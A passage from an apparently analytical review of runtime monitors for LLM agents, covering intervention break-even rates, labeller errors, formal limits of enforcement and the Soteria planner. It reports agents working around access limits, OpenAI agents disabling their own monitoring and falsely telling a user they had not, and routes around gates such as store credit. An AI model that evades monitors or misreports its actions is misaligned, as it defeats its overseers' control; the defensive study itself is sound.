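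### Some disruptions are chance

Repeated runs of an agent often end differently even without a monitor, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions are due to chance. Vasudev and colleagues did not include a second run without the monitor to show how many to expect by chance.

Their other results allow an estimate of how often a rerun alone would change the outcome. Qwen answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in a single run, and at least one of two runs was right on 68%. So on about 11% of all questions the first run fails and the second succeeds, and on about another 11% the reverse happens. Running the agent again would therefore "recover" 11/43, or 26%, of its failures and "disrupt" 11/57, or 19%, of its successes.

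In the batch of 100 questions, the critic's interventions disrupted 11 of Qwen's tasks and recovered 7, while a plain rerun would be expected to disrupt 11 and recover 11. Most or all of Qwen's disruptions could therefore be ordinary variation, and if the interventions did any harm, it may have been mainly by preventing recoveries. Chance alone does not explain MiniMax's drop in success rate from 64% to 38%. At least 41% of its successes became failures, compared with about 17% expected in a plain rerun.

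Chance makes a useless monitor appear to be about to become useful. If a monitor does nothing and a share x of tasks flips in each direction by chance, r is x/p and d is x/(1 − p), so the break-even rate is exactly p. Testers should report r and d next to the same rates for a second run without the monitor.

### Better critics, thresholds and messages

Vasudev and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time to find the cause of the losses. A critic with 14 billion parameters, 23 times as many as the original, did no better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.905 using the same training settings and 0.927 using the best ones. The researchers blame the narrow training data, which came from two benchmarks.

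Changing the threshold also did not bring Qwen's success on HotpotQA back to the 57% it reached without a critic. Success was between 43% and 54% at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, with no clear trend, which is consistent with noise on 100 questions. Random rollbacks show more clearly how interruption itself affects success. Qwen succeeded on 48.3% of questions when the software undid a random fifth of the steps and 41.7% when it undid half.

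The wording of the message mattered more, and its effect differed between agents. One test replaced the standard warning with a short explanation, written by the agent's own model, of why the flagged action might be wrong. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The model writing those explanations had little information, because the critic supplied only a probability of failure. A monitor for stated rules can name the rule at risk and what it still requires. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, relevant explanations helped the agent finish its tasks. Reminders about specific rules seem likely to disrupt fewer runs than a general warning that something may be wrong, though nobody has compared the two directly.

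### What a perfect forecast would gain

If the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues calculated this for rollback on HotpotQA and compared it with running the agent twice and always choosing the better run:

| Agent | Gain from perfectly targeted rollback | Gain from the better of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
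| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

The researchers conclude that better prediction has little to offer. This holds for rollback, which can raise task success by at most 4 to 8 points, but other interventions may have a higher limit. Rollback recovers about 18% of Qwen's failures, fewer than the 26% that starting again would recover. An intervention that recovered half of Qwen's failures could raise task success by up to 21 points.

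Choosing between finished runs requires a way to tell which is better. The researchers tried using the critic's scores on questions where one of two runs had succeeded. The critic picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to rule out a useful critic, but the results give no reason to expect one.

### The 50-task pilot

Before a team switches on a monitor, Vasudev and colleagues advise it to run 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions, estimate the three rates, and go ahead only if the failure rate is above break-even by some margin. They tried this on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen. The agent failed 89% of the time, r was 12% and d was 56%. The break-even rate is

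0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

Since 89% is higher, the intervention should help. The expected change is

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The large disruption rate does little damage here because the agent has so few successes to lose.

These percentages match 150 runs in which the intervention recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. If the intervention made no difference and the runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still happen about 23% of the time. The pilot could therefore easily have led to the wrong conclusion, even though the one it led to was right.

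It also badly overestimated the size of the effect. Across all 202 tasks, Qwen failed 94.2% of the time. At that failure rate, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points using the pilot's values of r and d, but rollback, which had done best in the pilot, gained at most 2.1 points. This is probably because the other tasks were harder, so the agent could complete fewer of them even with a second chance.

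The paper's recovery and disruption counts for the other two benchmarks can't be used to check the method because they conflict with the main text. The counts for MiniMax are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success nearly unchanged, but the main text reports 7.3 disruptions for every recovery.

A pilot of this size is still worth running. If a sixth of the tasks change outcome, as in the ALFWorld pilot, a pilot with 50 tasks and one run per condition measures the change in success to within about 11 percentage points either way. That is enough to catch a collapse like MiniMax's before it reaches customers, but far too imprecise to confirm a gain of 3 points or show that a monitor is harmless.

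### Counting violations as well

Vasudev and colleagues' critic predicts failed tasks, so its interventions are useful only if they raise task success. Reddy and colleagues point out that a rule monitor may be valuable even if it lowers task success, because it prevents unsafe actions. Their own gates improved both safety and task success.

The accounting extends to violations with three more rates. Let v be the share of runs that break a rule without the monitor. Let a be the share of those that keep the rules with it, and b the share of rule-keeping runs that break a rule only when the monitor intervenes. If a violation is as bad as losing L completed tasks, the monitor's value per run is

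p × r − (1 − p) × d + L × [v × a − (1 − v) × b]

The term with b is easy to forget. A reminder to pay a refund within two steps could push the agent to pay before confirming the customer's identity, which would prevent a breach of Rule 2 but cause a breach of Rule 1.

Monitor A reduced violations from 70 to 20 in 200 runs. Suppose it prevented 52 of the original 70 and caused 2 new ones. The net reduction is then 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25 violations per run, and the loss in task success is 0.025 per run. The monitor is therefore worthwhile if a violation is worse than losing a tenth of a task, which almost any organization would accept.

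A monitor that affected its agent the way the critic affected MiniMax would lose 26 tasks per 100 runs, which would be much harder to justify. If the agent broke a rule in 2% of runs, the monitor could prevent at most two violations per 100 runs, so each violation would have to be at least as bad as losing 13 completed tasks for the monitor to be worthwhile. A large fraud may be that bad, unlike a late refund, but a gate would probably prevent the fraud with fewer lost tasks.

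Some tasks change value when the rules count:

| Without the monitor | With the monitor | Counting completions only | Counting compliance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays without an identity check | pays after an identity check | no change | recovery |
| pays without an identity check | refuses to pay | disruption | violation averted |
| pays correctly | never pays, although the refund is due | disruption | disruption and a new violation |
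| turns away a valid return | accepts the return and never pays | no change | new violation |

The simplest way to handle this is to calculate p, r and d for compliant success. L should then cover only the harm a violation does beyond the lost task.

The low rate of violations also means that a tester may get different results from those of Vasudev and colleagues. Their agents failed between 30% and 94% of tasks, so many of the interrupted runs were likely to fail anyway. Where violations are rare, the loss in task success depends largely on how often the monitor disrupts runs that needed no help.

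### What agents do after a block

A blocked agent can choose a permitted action, repeat the forbidden one, give up, or look for another way to get the same result. It can complete the task within the rules only if it chooses a permitted action.

Sah and colleagues describe a case where this worked. An airline agent tried to change a booking without checking who the customer was, and the verifier rejected the call and named the missing check. The agent then asked for the customer's details, confirmed them and completed the change.

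Such endings were rare in their tests. They report that the agent looped or stalled instead of finding a safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions, and they conclude that agents recover poorly from being blocked. Other figures in the same paper suggest that blocking had less effect than this implies. More than 95% of the time, the verifier rejected only one proposal before letting the agent continue. Among runs without tool errors, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected something and 21.3% when it rejected nothing, so about four in five failed either way. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded only 7.7% of the time, but difficult tasks probably produce more of both.

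Dantas and colleagues, whose survey relies on these experiments, go further and argue that an agent that cannot carry out an unsafe plan will search for another unsafe route to the same goal. They rate the certainty of the underlying finding as very low because it rests on one study. In that study, the agent's main route was to invent customer identifiers it should have obtained from the customer or a tool.

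If blocking drove agents to this, completed tasks with a violation should become more common once a verifier is present. They did not:

| Agent and tasks | Completed with a violation, plain agent | Completed with a violation, with planner and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.3% | 2.6% |

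The agents invented identifiers with or without a verifier, so the results are better evidence that the verifier missed this kind of violation than that it caused it.

Dantas and colleagues also suggest why an agent might make more mistakes after a block. A history that contains a refusal may be rare in the agent's training data. Models make more mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and those mistakes lead to situations that are even less familiar. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. They present this explanation as an untested hypothesis.

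They expect warnings to avoid the problem, because a warning leaves the agent free to continue with its plan. The evidence is divided. Re-prompting reduced task success less than halting did in ProbGuard's household tests, but halting gives the agent no chance to recover. In Vasudev and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, MiniMax's success rate was 35% to 37% with warnings and about 38% with rollbacks, so warnings did at least as much harm as rollbacks.

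Stronger agents sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models, and in two of them Claude worked around a limit on what it could reach. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. These incidents show that a capable model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, but they cannot show how often a model stops when it should.

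A gate on the refund tool is therefore not enough if the refund agent can send the same money as store credit. Rule 1 should cover every way of paying a customer, and the labeller should recognise all of them. Testers should also count violations for the rest of the run after a block, because a log of rejected calls would record the refused refund as a success for the monitor even if the agent issued the credit a minute later.

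Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This removes the opportunity to misuse the web, but also rules out every task that needs it.

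A shop would lose too many customers if it ended every conversation after one blocked call, since a mistake about an identity check is easy to correct. It could instead explain the rejection and let the agent try again, then bring in an employee after three rejections in a row, because Sah and colleagues' agents almost never succeeded after that point.

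## What can be guaranteed about a black-box agent

Once a shop has decided how its monitor warns, blocks and calls in an employee, it may want to make a stronger claim, perhaps to an auditor: the monitor ensures that the refund agent keeps its rules. That claim has five premises:

1. The written rule says what the shop meant.
2. The labels are right.
3. Every relevant action passes the monitor before it takes effect.
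4. The forecast fits the agent as it behaves now.
5. A safe action remains, and the intervention takes it.

If one of them is false, the agent can break a rule while the monitor does exactly what its designers intended.

### When the written rule misses the point

In one of He and colleagues' airline tests, a customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The airline allows a cancellation if the booking was made within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the passenger has a business-class ticket or insurance. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail, upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it. τ²-bench gave the agent full credit because the final database matched the expected one. He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

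The formal version of the rule would probably still let an agent upgrade a booking to business class and then cancel it. The formula accepts a cancellation if any earlier lookup showed a business-class booking, so the agent only has to look up the booking again after the upgrade. The other formula about cancellations requires a check that the passenger hasn't flown yet, which doesn't block this workaround. An engineer could block it by making the formula use the class at the time of purchase, but only if someone has anticipated the workaround.

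One advantage of written rules is that a person can read all of them. He and colleagues needed 24 formulas for the airline and 33 for the retail shop. A language model drafted them, and the researchers then spent a few hours per benchmark going through the policy clause by clause. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they later audited the results. A formula also has a fixed meaning, so two people can use it to settle a disagreement about whether a run broke a rule, unlike an instruction to be careful with refunds.

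Some requirements don't fit a formula. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot. No rule about the order of tool calls would have prevented those statements. A shop can therefore claim at most that its agent satisfies the written formulas, and it should list any policies without a formula.

### What one wrong label does

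Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if its labeller is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a false fact or misses a relevant one. Under that assumption, whenever TRAC reports *violated* or *satisfied*, the verdict is correct for every possible continuation of the run. This guarantee does not cover runs whose verdict is *undecided*.

The theorem applies to the basic version of TRAC, which gives verdicts on what has already happened. It does not cover the predicted risks or show that a reminder or a replacement action will prevent a violation. Only experiments support TRAC's risk predictions and interventions.

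Language models don't meet the condition. Most of them reached 98% accuracy outside the truck problem, but even that leaves a mistake in many runs. A monitor that tracks three facts over 20 steps needs 60 labels. If errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Many of those errors won't affect a verdict, but accuracy is a poor guide to how many will. For example, if each of the three facts is true at only one step, a labeller that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every identity check.

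The effect of a single mistake is easiest to follow through formula progression. Rule 1 is

((not refunded) until confirmed) or always (not refunded)

The procedure rewrites "A until B" to true if B holds now, leaves it unchanged if only A holds, and rewrites it to false if neither does. Suppose a customer gives the wrong code at step 2, and the agent thanks them and carries on. A labeller that reads the conversation mistakes this for a successful check and marks *confirmed*.

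| Step | What happens | What remains, correct labels | What remains, one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks for the code | Rule 1 | Rule 1 |
| 2 | gets a wrong code and thanks the customer | Rule 1 | true |
| 3 | accepts the return | Rule 1 | true |
| 4 | proposes the refund | false, so the gate rejects it | true, so the gate allows it |

Once the formula is true it stays true, so correct labels at steps 3 and 4 can't repair the mistake. The shop pays a stranger, and the log records the run as satisfying Rule 1.

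The labeller can also miss a correct code from the customer. The formula then becomes false at step 4, and the gate rejects a proper refund. Because the return is already accepted, the gate for Rule 1 causes a breach of Rule 2 unless someone corrects the label by step 8.

Even with an imperfect labeller, the shop can estimate how often the gate will fail. Suppose the labeller wrongly reports a successful check at 1% of steps, and the refund comes after four steps. At most 4% of runs then have a false confirmation before the refund. If the agent tries to issue the refund without a check in 5% of runs, and the two mistakes are independent, about 0.2% of runs end in a forbidden refund. But the mistakes may well be correlated, because a fraudster who convinces the agent that the check succeeded may also convince a language-model labeller reading the same conversation. The rate could then approach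 4%.

The best remedy is to take the label from a database that records the fact. The shop's login system stores whether the code matched, and the gate can query it again at the moment of the refund instead of relying on a label from step 2. This doesn't work for a label such as "the agent explained the fee clearly", because the labeller has to judge the text.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

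In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while working on code (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One suppressed alerts, and the other disconnected a program from the monitor and then told the user it hadn't. Both had considered whether to leave the safeguards alone, but took routine instructions as permission to change them. OpenAI called this a possible case of "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

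A monitor can't stop actions it never receives, even if its rules and labels are correct. Actions can bypass a monitor even if the agent doesn't edit it. For example, a payment in store credit can bypass a gate on refunds, and so can a payment that an employee makes by hand. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates let calls through unchecked if the gates' own code crashes.

A shop can guard fairly well against an agent switching off its monitor. It can put the check inside the payment service, under an account the agent can't use, and have the service refuse any payment without an approval. OpenAI's agents were harder to contain this way because their job was to change code, and the monitoring was part of the code.

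Basin et al. (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. No monitor can prevent time from passing, for example. If Rule 2 required a refund within an hour instead of within five steps, the monitor could block every action the agent proposed and the deadline would still pass.

### When the forecast describes a different agent

A predictive monitor's statistical guarantees, whether from ProbGuard's sample-size bounds or from conformal methods, normally apply to runs without interventions. They therefore weaken once the monitor's warnings change what the agent does. TRAC's forecasts have the same limitation, because they are based on samples of what the agent would do without intervention.

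Collecting new data doesn't automatically solve this. In the earlier example, the agent that owed a refund and had two steps left paid in time in 64% of past runs, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 sends a reminder. Suppose 90% of refunds arrive in time with the reminder, and the shop later refits its model on these new runs. The model now estimates a 90% chance of a refund in time, which is accurate only if the reminder is sent. Because 90% is above the threshold, the monitor stops sending reminders, and the agent goes back to paying in time in 64% of runs.

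The shop can avoid this problem by recording each reminder as part of the state, so that the model estimates situations with and without a reminder separately. It would still need some runs without reminders, and would have to accept the late refunds in those runs.

When a company rents its agent's model, an update can suddenly change the agent's behavior, and a violation rate measured on the old version may not hold for the new one. To be 95% confident that the new version breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of runs, the company would have to observe about 300 runs with no violations. Testing before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that existing evaluations had not captured those failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations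 and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

The agent may also behave differently because it knows about the monitor. In both October cases, the agents thought about the monitoring before they changed it, and OpenAI is now developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. If an agent behaves better when it expects someone to check, monitored runs will make it look safer than it is, and adding more of them will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

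A shop can treat the forecast as valid only for a limited time. It can pin the model version and, every week, compare predicted with actual violations in conversations where the monitor didn't intervene. This gives the shop evidence of how the agent behaved recently, but no guarantee of how it will behave with the next customer.

### A gate on Rule 1 needs no forecast

The gate that enforces Rule 1 avoids all of these problems because it checks only the refund that the agent has proposed. Its decision doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to propose the refund, whether the provider has recently updated the model, or whether the agent has information about the gate. The other premises still have to hold, but a safe action is always available because refusing the refund always satisfies Rule 1.

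Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much a gate depends on the agent behind it. Their agent worked through a procurement project in which it had to carry out each step once, when the user asked for it, and only if the earlier steps were complete. It also had to decline steps that the user had cancelled. The researchers kept the rules, the model and the conversations the same and changed only how information about finished, blocked and cancelled steps reached the agent. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, without step-by-step reasoning:

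| What the agent gets | Projects with no mistake |
|---|---|
| the conversation so far | 38% |
| an accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| an instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| the same instruction, and a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

With the accurate checklist, almost half the projects still had a mistake. In one conversation, the agent noted that a step was marked as done on the checklist, then repeated it. When the agent reasoned step by step, the gate was no longer significantly better than the instructions alone, so a more capable agent narrows the difference.

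The researchers also calculated how an agent would perform behind the gate if it had no memory and tried to do whatever the user mentioned. If the gate had perfect information about the project, this agent would never make a mistake. With the information that a language model extracted from the user's instructions, the score would be 99%.

The gate can only be as good as that information. In the procurement test, the component that matched each request to a step was right at least 99.7% of the time. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when a promised action is due, the same kind of gate pushed a smaller Qwen model below the score it reached with only the conversation. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, by contrast, a gate raised the larger model's success from 39% to 54%. It changed nothing for the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy. In the refund shop, a gate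 is therefore much better suited to checking whether the code matched than to judging whether the customer seems upset.

### What a monitor can force

Research on the limits of monitors like these long predates language-model agents. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only stop it. The monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, in the technical sense of rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterward.

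Schneider says explicitly that the converse of this result fails, so some safety properties cannot be enforced, though writers sometimes shorten the result to "exactly the safety properties". *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) comes close to the shorter version. In its model, the monitor can stop every action and can therefore enforce every safety property that a computer can check, except the rule that counts everything as a violation, even doing nothing.

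Rule 1 is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the run just before a forbidden refund. Whether Rule 2 is a safety property depends on how the shop counts a run that ends early. If ending the conversation with a refund still due doesn't count as a breach, Rule 2 is also a safety property, because the breach happens at step 8. Schneider gives a similar example, a policy that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed time. A halting monitor can then enforce Rule 2 by stopping the agent after step 7, but the customer never gets the money.

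The shop would surely count it as a breach if a run ended after the agent accepted a return but before it issued the refund, even though a longer run that reached the refund would keep the rule. A halting monitor can't wait for the refund, since the run may end at any step, so it can enforce the rule only by stopping the agent before it accepts any return. Schneider warns about this kind of solution, because enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, even in the extreme case where the stricter rule forbids every run.

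Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce strictly more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert its own. For Rule 2, it could insert the refund at step 8, or hold back the acceptance until the agent issues the refund and then release both together. Their proof treats the program's actions as a fixed sequence that the monitor edits. But a language model chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one, so an agent whose acceptance seems to have had no effect may try again or apologise to the customer. Inserting a refund also helps only if the payment service is working and Rule 1 allows the payment, and neither suppressing nor inserting actions is enough in the case of the customer with the coat.

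Prohibitions are also easier to combine. Schneider points out that halting monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, because each one only rules out runs, and ruling out more runs can't break a safety property. A shop can therefore add a tenth gate without rechecking whether the other nine still prevent their violations, although the agent may complete fewer tasks. This guarantee doesn't extend to a monitor that inserts refunds, because one rule may require a refund that another forbids.

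Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can't exactly enforce a violation budget, such as "at most 1% of runs may break a rule", because the budget describes a collection of runs and the monitor checks each run separately. It can only enforce something stricter, such as no violations at all. The same is true of a rule that the agent must treat two groups of customers alike.

Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged. A gate on Rule 1 with correct labels is both sound and transparent. It never changes a run that would have completed its task within the rules, so it can't lower compliant success. A monitor that acts on forecasts can't be transparent unless its forecasts are perfect. If it interrupts runs with a predicted risk of 60%, and the prediction is calibrated,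 40% of those runs would have obeyed the rule.

### Soteria plans first and then enforces

Soteria, He and colleagues' own system, tries to make sure that a safe course of action exists before the agent acts. A language model writes a plan for the task as a small program, with branches for the different answers a tool might give. Dafny, an automatic proof checker, then tests whether every path through the plan follows the rules, calls each tool correctly and avoids dead ends. If the check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. For example, if a plan would cancel a flight without checking whether the passenger has already flown, Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tools.

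The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, but by default it doesn't have to follow them. A gate called SpecMonitor therefore checks each call against the rules before the call runs. If SpecMonitor blocks a call, the agent can go back to the plan to find another way forward.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three guardrails: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, another system that checks rules at runtime. Soteria had no violations with any of the four language models. No other setup kept the rules in more than 93% of runs. The table gives compliant success for the best of the four alternatives, then for Soteria:

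| Agent | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Scoring by Soteria's own rules almost guaranteed the zero violations. The gains in compliant success are more interesting, but they vary in strength. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping intervals. The gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, from 53 to 103 successes out of 114, is far too large to be chance.

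Much of that gain seems to have little to do with safety. Without a plan, Opus made the required database change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human, in one case after looking up everything it needed for an exchange. The plan included an instruction to make the change. A shop whose agent already makes such changes without a plan would probably see a smaller gain.

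He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility "need not be traded off", but their Toolathlon results don't fully support this. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, counting those with violations, and with Soteria it completed 8. Haiku went from 7 to 4. With so few tasks, these differences could be chance, but they suggest that Soteria reduces task completion. Opus would be giving up 5 completed tasks for 19 runs without a violation, or about 0.26 tasks per run, which many organisations would gladly accept.

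The guardrails that Soteria was compared with also show that a real monitor can be far from the transparent one in the theory. Agent Behavioral Contracts lowered Opus's compliant success on retail tasks from 46.5% to 29.8%. That drop is hard to attribute to chance alone, even though it is one comparison among many. Either the checks interfered with runs that followed the rules, or their presence changed how the agent worked.

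Another test shows where Soteria's guarantee comes from. On the airline tasks, the researchers started with an unchecked plan and added the other parts one at a time:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, rules kept | GPT-5.4-mini, compliant success | Gemini 3 Flash, rules kept | Gemini 3 Flash, compliant success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without a check | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
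| Checked plan built from reusable parts | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| The same, with SpecMonitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Checking the plan made little difference on its own, because the agent didn't have to follow it. The gate removed the remaining violations and brought the largest gain in compliant success. No version had the gate without a plan, so the table can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a block.

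Soteria has to restart its planning at each turn of a conversation, which makes it expensive for customer service. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, each compliant success cost about $0.21, compared with $0.06 for AgentSpec. With Opus on retail tasks, each compliant success cost $0.71 with Soteria and $0.80 with the unguarded agent, because many more tasks succeeded with Soteria.

The proof about a plan holds only if each tool does what its description promises and any decision left to a language model meets the stated conditions. The software checks those decisions at runtime. Plans also can't contain loops. If a tool's result contradicts its description, Soteria stops the run, but by then the tool has already acted. A few rules depend on a tool's result, so SpecMonitor can finish checking them only after the call.

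SpecMonitor enforces prohibitions more strongly than obligations. It checks before each call whether the call is forbidden, but checks for missing required actions only when the task ends. For the refund agent, that final check would detect that the customer hadn't been paid, but it wouldn't issue the payment. The rules also cover only tool calls, so the agent could promise a refund it isn't allowed to give and still score 100%. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent finishes the task.

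Before Soteria appeared, Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found no method that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the rules and harmless to task success all at once. They also noted that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Soteria covers longer horizons because Dafny checks the whole plan, but it still relies on people to get the meaning of the rules right.

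In the coat example, suppose the shop accurately describes its identity check, including the possibility that it fails and can't be repeated the same day. Dafny would then reject any plan that accepts the return before the check, because if the check failed, every ending would break a rule. The planner would have to put the check first. But an agent that ignores the plan can still accept the return at step 3, and SpecMonitor, like any other gate, will allow it.

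Soteria has a strict mode that closes this gap by permitting only the actions in a fully verified plan, which makes the agent less flexible. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel one booking and also asks about another. In the default mode the agent can look up the second booking, but strict mode blocks that harmless request because the plan doesn't include it.
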